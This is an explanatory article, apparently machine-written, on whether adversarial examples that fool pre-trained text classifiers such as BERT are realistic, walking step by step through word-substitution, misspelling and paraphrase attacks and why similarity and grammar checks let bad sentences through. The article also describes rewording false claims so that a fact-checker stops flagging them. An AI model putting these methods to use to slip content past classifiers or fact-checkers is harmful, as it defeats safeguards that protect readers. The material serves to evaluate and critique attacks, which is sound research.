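# Are adversarial examples that fool pre-trained language models realistic?

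## What is a textual adversarial example, and when does it count as realistic?

A textual adversarial example is text deliberately altered so that a language model gets it wrong, although the right answer has stayed the same. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Researchers use a program that tries one small change after another until the classifier gives a different answer. Since 2019, many researchers have reported fooling the classifier on more than 80 percent of the texts they tried. It is less clear whether the altered texts keep their original meaning and whether anyone would write them.

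*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a collection of movie reviews. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had learned to label such reviews as positive or negative. Changing "film" to "films" in the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's label, though a reader would see the same opinion of the movie in both versions.

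Many examples are less clear-cut. In one from the same paper, TextFooler, a widely used attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms, changed the review "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". A reader can probably still guess that this is praise, but the odd wording would make them wonder who wrote it.

### Models, attackers and test sentences

BERT is a pre-trained language model. In pre-training, a neural network learns from large amounts of unlabelled text, in BERT's case mostly by guessing hidden words. Developers then fine-tune the network by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples until it can do one job, such as sorting reviews. RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two later models that recur in this research, go through the same two stages. Most studies attack versions with around 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network),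 which are far smaller than the chat models of 2026. Nearly all the careful measurements of realism date from 2019 to 2024 and concern these small classifiers.

The model under attack is called the victim model, and attackers differ in how much they know about it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Such an attacker can directly compute which words most affect the model's answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the model's output. Some black-box attacks, such as TextFooler, need the model's confidence scores, while others need only the predicted label. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that a more realistic victim might reveal only its label.

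Attacks also differ in whether they change characters, words or whole sentences. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, show several attacks on one favourable review, whose author wrote that a movie had seldom "so closely matched the spirit of a man and his work". A character-level attack introduced misspellings, turning "movie" into "moviMe" and "spirit" into "sptrit". TextFooler, a word-level attack, produced "so closely confronted the esprit of a fella and his cooperate". A sentence-level attack rewrote the review as "There's rarely a film of a man and his job." The classifier labelled all of these versions negative. Only the sentence-level version reads smoothly, but it no longer praises the movie.

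Attackers take their starting texts from public test sets, and the same few turn up again and again. The average lengths below come from Wang and colleagues for SST-2 and otherwise from the paper that introduced TextFooler, by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*

| Dataset | Texts | Answer the model must give | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Single sentences from movie reviews on Rotten Tomatoes | Positive or negative | 20 |
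| SST-2 | Movie-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Positive or negative | 20 |
| IMDB | Whole movie reviews | Positive or negative | 215 |
| Yelp | Whole customer reviews; one or two stars count as negative, four or five as positive | Positive or negative | 152 |
| SNLI | Pairs of sentences based on image captions | Whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither | 8 |
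| MNLI (also MultiNLI) | Pairs of sentences from speech, fiction and government reports | As for SNLI | 11 |

Some studies also use AG News, in which the model must name the topic of a short news item. The length of a text affects how much damage a reader will notice. To flip BERT's answers, TextFooler changed an average of 16.7 percent of the words in MR sentences, or about three words in twenty. In IMDB reviews it changed 6.1 percent, or about thirteen words spread over a couple of long paragraphs.

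### A definition, and two ways to count

Write x for the original text, y for its correct label, x′ for the altered text and F for the victim model. In the scheme of Morris and colleagues, an attack on a classifier succeeds when

F(x) = y, F(x′) ≠ y, and C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) all hold.

Each C is a constraint that the alteration must satisfy. Jin and colleagues state only one, Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, which requires some measure of similarity between the two texts to be at least ε.

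The formula has no term for the correct label of x′. It relies on the constraints to ensure that y is still correct. Suppose an attack changes "amazing" to "awful" and the similarity measure allows the change. The model's prediction switches from positive to negative, which counts as a successful attack under the formula even though the new prediction is correct. Much of the argument over realism is about how often this happens.

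Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use the term more broadly in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, to cover any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as an innocent text. In research on language classifiers, the term nearly always refers more narrowly to an alteration of an existing text.

Two measures summarise how well an attack worked. Let n be the number of test texts, c the number that the model classifies correctly before the attack, and s the number of those c texts for which the attack finds a successful alteration.

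Attack success rate = s / c

After-attack accuracy = (c − s) / n

If a model classifies eight of ten reviews correctly, the attack targets only those eight. If it succeeds on six, the success rate is 6/8, or 75 percent, and the after-attack accuracy is 2/10, or 20 percent. The two percentages don't add up to 100 because only the after-attack accuracy includes the two reviews the model had already misclassified. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, part of the manual for a popular software library of attacks, gives a real example with 200 movie-review sentences. The model initially classified 157 correctly, and the attack flipped 128 of them, for a success rate of 81.5 percent and an after-attack accuracy of 14.5 percent.

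Both figures depend heavily on how strict the constraints are. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports results for two attacks on Yelp reviews that use BERT's predictions as replacement words. BERT-Attack, which accepts a sentence similarity score as low as 0.2, succeeded 93 percent of the time. BAE, which requires 0.936, succeeded 32 percent of the time. Both attacks targeted the same fine-tuned model, so we learn rather little about a model from a success rate quoted without its constraints.

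### Why a change to text cannot be invisible

Language researchers took the idea of an adversarial example from research on images. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that adding faint noise to a picture could make an image classifier err, even though a person saw no difference. In a well-known case, a classifier labels an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. A picture consists of many thousands of numbers, and an attacker can change each one by less than the eye can detect. Because the original and altered pictures look identical to a person, the correct label is the same for both.

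Even the smallest possible change to a text, a different character, is visible to a reader, and a single word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Xu and colleagues therefore say that an altered text should be fluent and keep its original label, in addition to meeting the two criteria that suffice for images (the classifier errs, and the new input resembles the old). An image that resembles the original more or less automatically meets the added criteria too. For text, someone has to check them separately, and Xu and colleagues hold that only a person can judge whether the original label still applies.

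If a change to a text can't be invisible, researchers have to specify what other constraints it must meet. Morris and colleagues sort these constraints into four kinds and illustrate how each can be violated by altering the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

A constraint on meaning, called semantics, rules out "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" Its usual purpose is to keep the correct label fixed, but preserving meaning doesn't always do that. If the task is to tell Early Modern from Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

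Grammaticality is a separate requirement from preserving meaning. It rules out "Shall I compares thee", which keeps the original meaning but is ungrammatical. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker would care about this requirement.

Overlap is how closely the characters of two texts match. A common constraint limits edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" takes far more changes than any sensible limit would allow.

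To be non-suspicious, an adversarial example must look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical enough and keeps the meaning of the original line, but it fails this test because Shakespeare never used "gonna", which was first recorded in 1806. What looks suspicious also depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues remark that a sentence might pass in a kindergartner's homework but stand out in an academic paper.

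Most attacks are meant to satisfy more than one of these conditions. Synonym-swapping attacks such as TextFooler are meant to satisfy all four. Misspelling attacks don't require correct grammar, and paraphrasing attacks don't require overlap with the original text.

### Validity and naturalness

Validity and naturalness matter most for realism. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) defines an altered text as valid if people see the same property of interest in it as in the original, which for a classifier means the same label. It defines the text as natural if people think a human wrote it.

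Attacks on one sentence from MR show that an adversarial example can be valid or natural without being both. The reviewer promises viewers who can get past the slow parts that "you'll be rewarded with some fine acting". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, showed two human evaluators how different attacks had changed the sentence. TextFooler's version ended "you'll be recompense with some wondrous acting". The evaluators accepted it as valid, since it is still praise, but judged that a computer had altered it. BAE's version ended "you'll be rewarded with some bad acting". It passed as human writing, perhaps with a touch of sarcasm, but was no longer valid because it didn't praise the acting.

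These are different kinds of failure. If BERT classifies the "bad acting" sentence as negative, that label is correct, so the case should not count as a successful attack, whatever the purpose of the test. In the "recompense" example, the model misclassifies a sentence that people still understand. The only doubt is whether the model would ever receive such a sentence outside a laboratory, which depends on who might send it and why.

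Validity has a looser and a stricter sense. Dyrmishi and colleagues require only that the correct label stay the same, while Morris and colleagues require the text's whole meaning to be preserved. One of the attacks compared in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news item. This change is valid in the looser sense because the story's topic does not depend on the day, but not in the stricter sense because the item now reports something different.

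Whether a word swap changes the correct answer also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues concede that replacing "kid" with "girl" could be a serious problem in the sentence-pair task, since "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running but not that a girl is. In a movie review, the same swap probably wouldn't change whether the review is positive or negative.

### Two senses of "realistic"

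People who call an adversarial example unrealistic may mean either that it is unlikely to occur in ordinary use, where nobody is trying to trick the model, or that it would not help someone who is trying to trick it.

The first sense of "realistic" concerns how often an example occurs. A stray plural, as in "films", is a slip people make every day, so a model that misreads a sentence because of one may also fail in ordinary use. But an example can be naturally worded and still be rare. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries to BERT for each MR sentence, and it targeted the words that most affected the model's prediction. When Jin and colleagues instead replaced the same share of words at random positions, still choosing the most damaging replacements, BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 86.0 to 68.3 percent, compared with 11.5 percent under the full attack. Accidental variation would presumably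 do less damage still, because it isn't chosen to fool the model. An attack's success rate measures the worst case a search can find, so it is a poor guide to how often a model will fail by chance.

The second sense is about purpose. Gilmer and colleagues consider an input adversarial because an adversary supplied it, and its closeness to an innocent original may not matter. The attackers they describe range from those who must make undetectable changes to those who may submit anything. Clumsy text can therefore be realistic in this sense, as long as the attacker has no reader to convince. Where people do read the text, Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that it is no threat if it is invalid or unnatural, because hate speech fails when readers do not recognise it as hateful, and an awkwardly worded phishing email arouses suspicion.

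There is little evidence about what real attackers do, and the best-known case concerns images of web pages. NIST describes a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in research papers.

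### The dispute

"Is BERT Really Robust?" (Jin et al., 2019) seemed to show that BERT was not robust. The paper's attack, TextFooler, lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 percent on MR and from 89.4 to 4.0 percent on SNLI. Other attacks soon achieved similar results, and many readers took them as proof that pre-trained language models were fragile.

Jin and colleagues required that an altered sentence keep its meaning, read naturally and receive the same label from people, and they reported supporting ratings from human judges. They also criticised earlier attacks for producing unnatural sentences, much as Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) had done in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. The two camps therefore largely agree on what a good adversarial example would be, but disagree about whether the published ones qualify.

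The critics think most textual adversarial examples do not count as realistic. Hauser and colleagues, whose title replies to Jin's, used crowd workers' ratings of individual word swaps to estimate that 96 to 99 percent of the successful attacks they analysed fail to preserve meaning. They attributed the attacks' success mainly to feeding the model poor data. Wang and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on non-natural samples, wrote that the sentences on which models fail mostly "do not appear in reality", and that judging robustness by them is unreasonable.

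This is a strong objection to the headline numbers but a weaker defence of the models, which might also have failed a fair test. Some examples do survive closer inspection. The "films" sentence, for instance, came from a version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues had deliberately made stricter. In a second paper from the same year, *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) again found most examples unnatural, but they concluded that the undetectable ones pose the real risk and deserve more attention.

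The debate has since moved to text written by large language models, where fluency is no longer much of an obstacle but validity still is. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to reword false claims so that an automatic fact-checker would stop marking them as refuted. One claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, while the evidence gave 2007. Mistral-7B's fluent rewrite changed the year to 2007. The fact-checker no longer marked the claim as refuted, so the attack succeeded by the usual measure, even though the rewrite had removed most of the falsehood it was supposed to keep.

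In the worst combination of attack and fact-checker, 294 of 375 rewrites succeeded by the usual measure, but only one of those still made the original false claim, according to an automatic check that matched human judgement 87.5 percent of the time. In other combinations, far more of the successful rewrites were valid. When GPT-4.1 put the false claims into more complicated sentences, its success rate against a BERT-based fact-checker fell only from 57 to 52 percent after invalid rewrites were excluded.

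## How do attacks choose their changes, and why do odd sentences pass their checks?

In most word-level attacks, a program finds the words that most affect the classifier's answer, looks up possible replacements, discards those that fail automatic checks, and tries the rest on the classifier until the label changes. The attacks differ mainly in where they get their replacements and what they check, and these choices largely determine what kind of bad sentence passes the checks.

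### TextFooler, step by step

Jin and colleagues published a TextFooler example that starts with a negative movie review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack targeted an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, but TextFooler attacks BERT in the same way.

The program begins by deleting each word in turn and submitting what is left to the classifier. Write F_Y(X) for the classifier's confidence in the correct label Y, and X∖w for the sentence without the word w. As long as the deletion leaves the label unchanged, the importance of the word is

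I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

Jin and colleagues don't give the scores for this sentence, but suppose the classifier is 90 percent confident that the full sentence is negative, and 70 percent confident once "contrived" is deleted. The word then scores 0.20. If deleting a word flips the label, the program also adds the increase in confidence for the new label, which moves the word up the list. The program then drops stop words, such as "the" and "in", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. That leaves eight of the twelve words in the example.

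Next, TextFooler takes the highest-scoring word and looks for replacements among word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that people use in similar ways have similar vectors. Opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" also occur in similar sentences, so ordinary word vectors are a poor guide to synonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues (2016) therefore adjusted a set of vectors by pulling known synonyms together and pushing known antonyms apart, which they called counter-fitting. TextFooler takes the 50 nearest neighbours in these counter-fitted vectors, as long as their similarity to the original word is above 0.7. Some later papers mistakenly say that it takes synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings.

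The program then filters the candidates twice. First, it keeps only those with the same part of speech as the original word. Then it puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, to compare the new sentence with the original. It drops any candidate whose similarity score is too low.

Finally, the program tries the remaining candidates on the classifier. If any flip the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence the most and moves on to the next word. If no candidate lowers the confidence, the word stays unchanged.

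In the example, TextFooler changed three words to produce "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality," which the classifier labeled positive. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so the first two changes can't have been enough. The new sentence is still a complaint, although "engineered" is milder than "contrived".

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that other outputs are worse. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", the attack replaced "shows" with "testify", which is close in meaning only when "show" means "give evidence". It also turned "A man with headphones is biking" into "A man with headphones is motorcycle". The part-of-speech filter failed here because "biking" can be either a noun or a verb.

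The sentence check helps a little. Without it, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "diction" in "their computer animated faces are very expressive". With it, the result was "their computer animated face are very affective", which is still ungrammatical. Removing the check lowered BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR only from 11.5 to 6.2 percent, so the check was not stopping most of the attacks.

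### Dictionary synonyms and genetic search

PWWS, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes its synonyms from WordNet. It ranks words by combining how much the classifier relies on each word with how much the best available synonym would lower the classifier's confidence. It then replaces words in that order.

A dictionary, like a set of vectors, can suggest words that don't fit the sentence, because most words have several senses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for this sense of "recommend", and "urge" and "advocate" for another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. PWWS pools the synonyms of every sense and has no further check on meaning or grammar, so it could produce "I highly urge it".

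The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses counter-fitted vectors, as TextFooler does, but searches for word changes with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely based on evolution. It makes many copies of the text, each with a different word replaced, and favours those that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It combines pairs of these copies by taking each word from one or the other, replaces another word at random in the result, and repeats the process until a copy fools the classifier.

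The version of the search in the software paper *TextAttack* (2020) uses 60 copies, up to 20 rounds and eight neighbours for each word, and changes at most 20 percent of the words. It also uses a language model to discard replacements that fit their surroundings badly. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the search is slow, needing an average of 6,493 queries for each IMDB review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler.

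### Why masked-word prediction offers antonyms

A word's neighbouring vectors and dictionary entries are the same whatever sentence it appears in. Several attacks from 2020 take the sentence into account by using a language model to suggest replacements. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, so an attacker can hide a word in a review and use BERT's predictions as candidate replacements.

BERT predicts words that fit the context, but opposites often fit equally well. In "I ___ this movie", both "like" and "hate" are grammatical, and both are common in reviews. Once the program hides the verb, the rest of the sentence doesn't show which one the reviewer wrote.

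BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) works in this way. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may suggest replacing "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". They try to exclude such cases by requiring the new word to have the same part of speech and the new sentence to be similar enough to the original. The part-of-speech filter can't exclude "bad", since both words are adjectives. The similarity filter is supposed to, but it doesn't always work, as BAE's "you'll be rewarded with some bad acting" shows.

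BAE's sentences are often much more fluent than TextFooler's. Garg and Ramakrishnan show both attacks on the favourable sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises." TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", which is ungrammatical and hard to understand. BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", which reads well but praises the film less.

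BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest replacements for a word while leaving the original word visible. Li, Ma and colleagues explain the choice with the sentence "I like the cat." If the attack hid "cat", nothing else in the sentence would favor it over "dog", whereas leaving it visible should produce more closely related suggestions. These can include opposites because, as the researchers acknowledge, BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms. For sentiment tasks, the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

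It mentions no such filter for sentence-pair tasks. In one of its published successful attacks on such a task, "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies". The correct label may stay the same, but the new sentence makes a different claim.

BERT-Attack also ranks words by importance, and Li, Ma and colleagues tested how much this matters. On MNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.1 percent to 7.9 percent when the attack started with the most important words, to 20.2 percent when the order was random, and to 27.2 percent when it started with the least important words. Ranking helps, but much of the attack's strength comes from having so many replacements to try.

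*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to edits that change the length of the text. Its attack, CLARE, can replace a word, insert one or merge two neighbouring words into one. It finds the best of these three actions for each position in the text, then applies the most damaging ones first. RoBERTa must assign the new word a high enough probability, and the new text must be similar enough to the original.

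Insertion keeps all the original words, but a new word can add a new fact. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) includes several of CLARE's outputs. In a news item about falling sales at Federated Department Stores, CLARE inserted "Apple" to make "Federated Department Apple Stores". The classifier changed its answer from business to science and technology, which is understandable for a story that now mentions Apple. In a restaurant review, CLARE changed "butternut squash ravioli" to "burnt squash ravioli".

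### Misspellings and paraphrases

DeepWordBug (Gao et al., 2018) misspells important words instead of replacing them with synonyms. It swaps two neighbouring letters, or adds, deletes or replaces one. BERT breaks unfamiliar words into fragments, so a misspelled "terrible" may lose its learned association with bad reviews. People can usually still read the word, so the meaning is more likely to survive than in most word-level attacks. But the text looks careless, and changing one letter can occasionally produce a different word.

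SCPN, which Iyyer and colleagues introduced in the same year, rewrites the whole sentence using a network trained on pairs of sentences with roughly the same meaning. The network takes a sentence and an outline of a grammatical structure, such as a question or a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause, and produces a paraphrase with that structure. An attacker can try different structures until the classifier misclassifies one of the paraphrases. Because the network generates every word from scratch, it can omit or change part of the content, and an outline that doesn't suit the sentence can make the paraphrase awkward.

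### How many replacements are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee studied the replacement words that word-level attacks propose. They took AG News items that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT and, for each word it had replaced, collected 30 candidates from each of three sources. They then used WordNet to classify the candidates. The table gives the average number of each kind among the 30 from each source.

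| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Another form of the same word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

TextFooler uses the first source, BAE the second and BERT-Attack the third, though Chiang and Lee describe BAE as using the third and BERT-Attack the second. Each source offers fewer than one synonym in the right sense per 30 candidates.

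These are the candidates before any checks, and the checks don't seem to pick out the few good ones. Chiang and Lee also classified the words that TextFooler ended up using against BERT on AG News. Of about 49,500 replacements, 0.8 percent were synonyms in the right sense and 90.9 percent fell under "anything else", compared with 0.7 and 90.7 percent of the candidates.

PWWS did better because it starts from WordNet, but by less than one would expect. Of 26,600 replacements, 20 percent were synonyms in the right sense according to the paper's main text, or 16 percent according to an appendix table. About three quarters were synonyms of some other sense. For example, "blood" became "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood.

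The counts probably make the attacks look somewhat worse than they are. Chiang and Lee used software to identify each word's sense, and such software makes mistakes. WordNet is also a strict standard. For the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", BERT's suggestions for "Sets" included "announces", which isn't a synonym but which few readers would object to. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the "anything else" group, so we don't know how many of those words were acceptable.

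Many clearly were not. For "Team" in the same headline, the candidates from the counter-fitted vectors included "Squad", but also "Appliance" and "Accoutrements". TextFooler's final version began "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight".

### What the checks measure

The most common check on meaning is the sentence similarity score. An encoder turns the original and altered texts into vectors u and v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

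cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. To see what lowers the score, Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in AG News items with words of a known kind, such as synonyms, antonyms or random common words. They compared the 15 words around each change, as TextFooler does. Antonyms scored about as well as synonyms. Even with random common words, the average score stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set the minimum at around 0.85 or lower.

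Most encoders did not learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, and the sentences compared here share most of theirs. Larger and newer encoders had much the same weakness. Two encoders trained further on human similarity ratings were better at detecting antonyms, but at least one still had trouble detecting synonyms used in the wrong sense.

How an attack applies the similarity score also matters. BAE, as Chiang and Lee describe it, compares each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps. Insertions raise the score because they leave the original words in place. When Garg and Ramakrishnan let BAE insert words as well as replace them, its average similarity score rose, but human raters found the results less natural. One sentence changed only by insertions read "This lovely film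 platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises."

Some attacks also require a minimum similarity between the old word and the new one. With counter-fitted vectors, this check excludes antonyms but is much worse at telling a synonym in the right sense from one in the wrong sense. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, Chiang and Lee found that it scored 0.98 for antonyms but 0.63 for wrong senses. It scored 0.43 for other forms of the same word, because "voted" is closer to "vote" than most real synonyms are. A higher minimum can therefore favour bad grammar. The stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues changed "Vote" to "Voted" in the headline "Venezuela Prepares for Chavez Recall Vote".

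BERTScore, a measure that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares texts word by word. BERT gives each word a vector that depends on its context. Every word in the original x is then matched with the most similar word in the altered text x′, and vice versa:

R = average over words i in x of max_j cos(x_i, x′_j)

P = average over words j in x′ of max_i cos(x_i, x′_j)

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R).

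Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, give an example in which "best" becomes "worst" in a seven-word sentence about an actor's screen work. If the six unchanged words match at 0.98 and "best" matches "worst" at 0.80, the BERTScore, which averages these matches, is about 0.95, even though the praise has become an insult. In the same study, BAE's altered texts had an average BERTScore of 95.1 percent, but human judges accepted fewer than one in eight of its apparent successes as valid.

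Two simpler checks limit the size of the change. One caps the share of words an attack can change. Changing "best" to "worst" alters one word in seven, or 14 percent, which is within the genetic attack's limit of 20 percent. In a long review, the same swap would alter less than 1 percent.

The other is edit distance, the count of single-character changes, which is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. A single edit turns "The sequel is now worth seeing" into "The sequel is not worth seeing", which reverses the judgment, while replacing "film" with "movie" takes five edits and barely affects the meaning.

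Researchers usually check grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program. It combines thousands of handwritten rules with statistics about unusual sequences of words. The usual test is that the altered text must not contain more errors than the original:

errors(x′) ≤ errors(x).

LanguageTool catches many bad sentences but misses many others. Morris and colleagues found that it detected additional errors in 50 percent of TextFooler's outputs and 32 percent of the genetic attack's. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item. It found nothing wrong with "Storage, servers bruises HP earnings update" or with a sentence that began "IBM to hires even more new workers". With other attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues found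 that LanguageTool flagged 17.7 percent of the altered texts, whereas people reported new errors in 40.6 percent.

The last common check is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, often GPT-2. If p(w_i | w_1 … w_{i−1}) is the probability that the model gives to each word after seeing the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1 … w_{i−1})).

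Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave every word a probability of one in 60, the perplexity would be 60. Jumbled text gets a high perplexity, but the measure doesn't compare the changed text with the original. Changing "The food was good" to "The food was bad" reverses the meaning but barely affects the perplexity. Perplexity can also penalize unusual sentences that people wrote.

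Li, Zhang and colleagues used several of these measures to compare attacks on BERT. The table shows their results for AG News, where the original texts had a perplexity of 62.8.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Grammar errors added | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| TextFooler with a language-model filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
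| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The big differences are probably real. Few people would prefer TextFooler's sentences to CLARE's. Smaller differences are less reliable. CLARE has the best result in every column, including grammar, which was checked with LanguageTool. Yet Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people reported grammar errors in 53.8 percent of CLARE's texts, the highest share for any attack in the study. BERT-Attack had the lowest, at 23.7 percent. The two studies used different samples, but the order probably wouldn't have reversed if LanguageTool were a good substitute for readers.

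Adding more checks helps only if they catch changes that the others miss. The change from "best" to "worst" is small, grammatical and fluent, and it barely affects BERTScore. Of the checks described here, the one on counter-fitted word vectors is the most likely to stop it, but BAE and CLARE don't use that check.

### Why a search finds the bad examples

An attack can produce mostly bad adversarial examples even when its checks are fairly good. From the sentences that pass, it picks one that changes the classifier's answer, and a sentence whose meaning has really changed is especially likely to do that.

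A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 altered reviews pass the checks, but 50 of them have changed from positive to negative in meaning. A good classifier will correctly label most of those 50 as negative, say 45. The other 950 are still positive, and the classifier mislabels 2 percent of them, or 19, as negative. All 64 count as successes for the attack, although the classifier is right about 45 of them. Invalid reviews therefore make up only 5 percent of those that passed the checks, but about 70 percent of the apparent successes.

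With a better classifier, a larger proportion of the apparent successes are invalid. If the classifier errs on only 1 percent of the reviews that are still positive, it makes about 10 real mistakes, but the same 45 correct answers are also counted as successes. More than four in five of the apparent successes are then invalid. The success rate would fall, but it would be an even poorer measure of the classifier's mistakes.

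An attack program can't distinguish these correct answers from real mistakes because it only has the original text's label. When several candidates change the model's prediction at the same step, TextFooler chooses the one most similar to the original, but it measures similarity with an encoder that often treats antonyms like synonyms.

Importance ranking adds to the problem because, in a sentiment task, the words that most affect a good classifier are often those that express the reviewer's opinion, such as "best" or "contrived". Changing these words is the most likely to change the opinion, which the attacker needs to preserve.

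A search that tries more sentences has more chances to find one that the checks wrongly allow. CLARE keeps only the most damaging change at each step. Liu and colleagues built an attack that uses CLARE's three actions and the same minimum probability and similarity, but keeps ten altered versions at each step. On Yelp, the success rate rose from 79.7 to 99.2 percent. The automatic quality scores also improved, so the additional successes weren't necessarily bad ones. But one of the new attack's successes changed a "drop in sales" to a "drop in online sales", which is fluent and grammatical but means something different.

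Grammar checks fail in the same way. Changes made by the stricter version of TextFooler had to pass LanguageTool, a grammar checker, but Chiang and Lee found that many of them were wrong verb forms, which LanguageTool tends to miss. They conclude that the attack exposed a weakness in the grammar checker as well as in the classifier.

This selection effect is strongest where one word can change the correct answer, as in short reviews and sentence pairs. It is weaker for news topics. The headline about the "Privy Remit" is still recognisably about spaceflight, so a classifier that assigns it to another topic has made a real mistake. The search may instead favour such sentences because the classifier saw few words like "remit" in its training headlines and is more likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar text.

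## What do human readers make of the altered sentences?

The people who invent an attack usually ask a few readers to check its output. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed the papers behind 15 attacks and found that three had no human check and two didn't give the number of judges. Eight had two to six judges. The largest check, with 297 people, was for an attack called TextBugger, but it covered only the naturalness of single words, not whole sentences.

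### What the inventors asked

Jin and colleagues' check of TextFooler is typical. It used 100 altered movie-review sentences from MR and 100 altered sentence pairs from SNLI. The attack targeted BERT on SNLI but an LSTM on MR. Two university-educated native English speakers did each evaluation task.

The judges first rated the grammar of original and altered texts, shown in mixed order, from 1 to 5. The MR originals averaged 4.22 and the altered versions 4.01. Next, they labelled the texts, and their labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92 percent of the time on MR and 85 percent on SNLI. Finally, they compared the two versions and judged whether the meaning was similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Jin and colleagues concluded that the altered texts were "legible, grammatical, and similar in meaning to the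 original texts".

These figures are less reassuring than they look. An average of 0.91 could mean that nine sentences in a hundred had a different meaning, or that eighteen were ambiguous. With only 100 sentences, sampling error alone means the true figure behind the 92 percent could be anywhere from about 85 to 96 percent. Nobody asked the judges whether the sentences looked altered, although Jin and colleagues had said adversarial examples should look natural.

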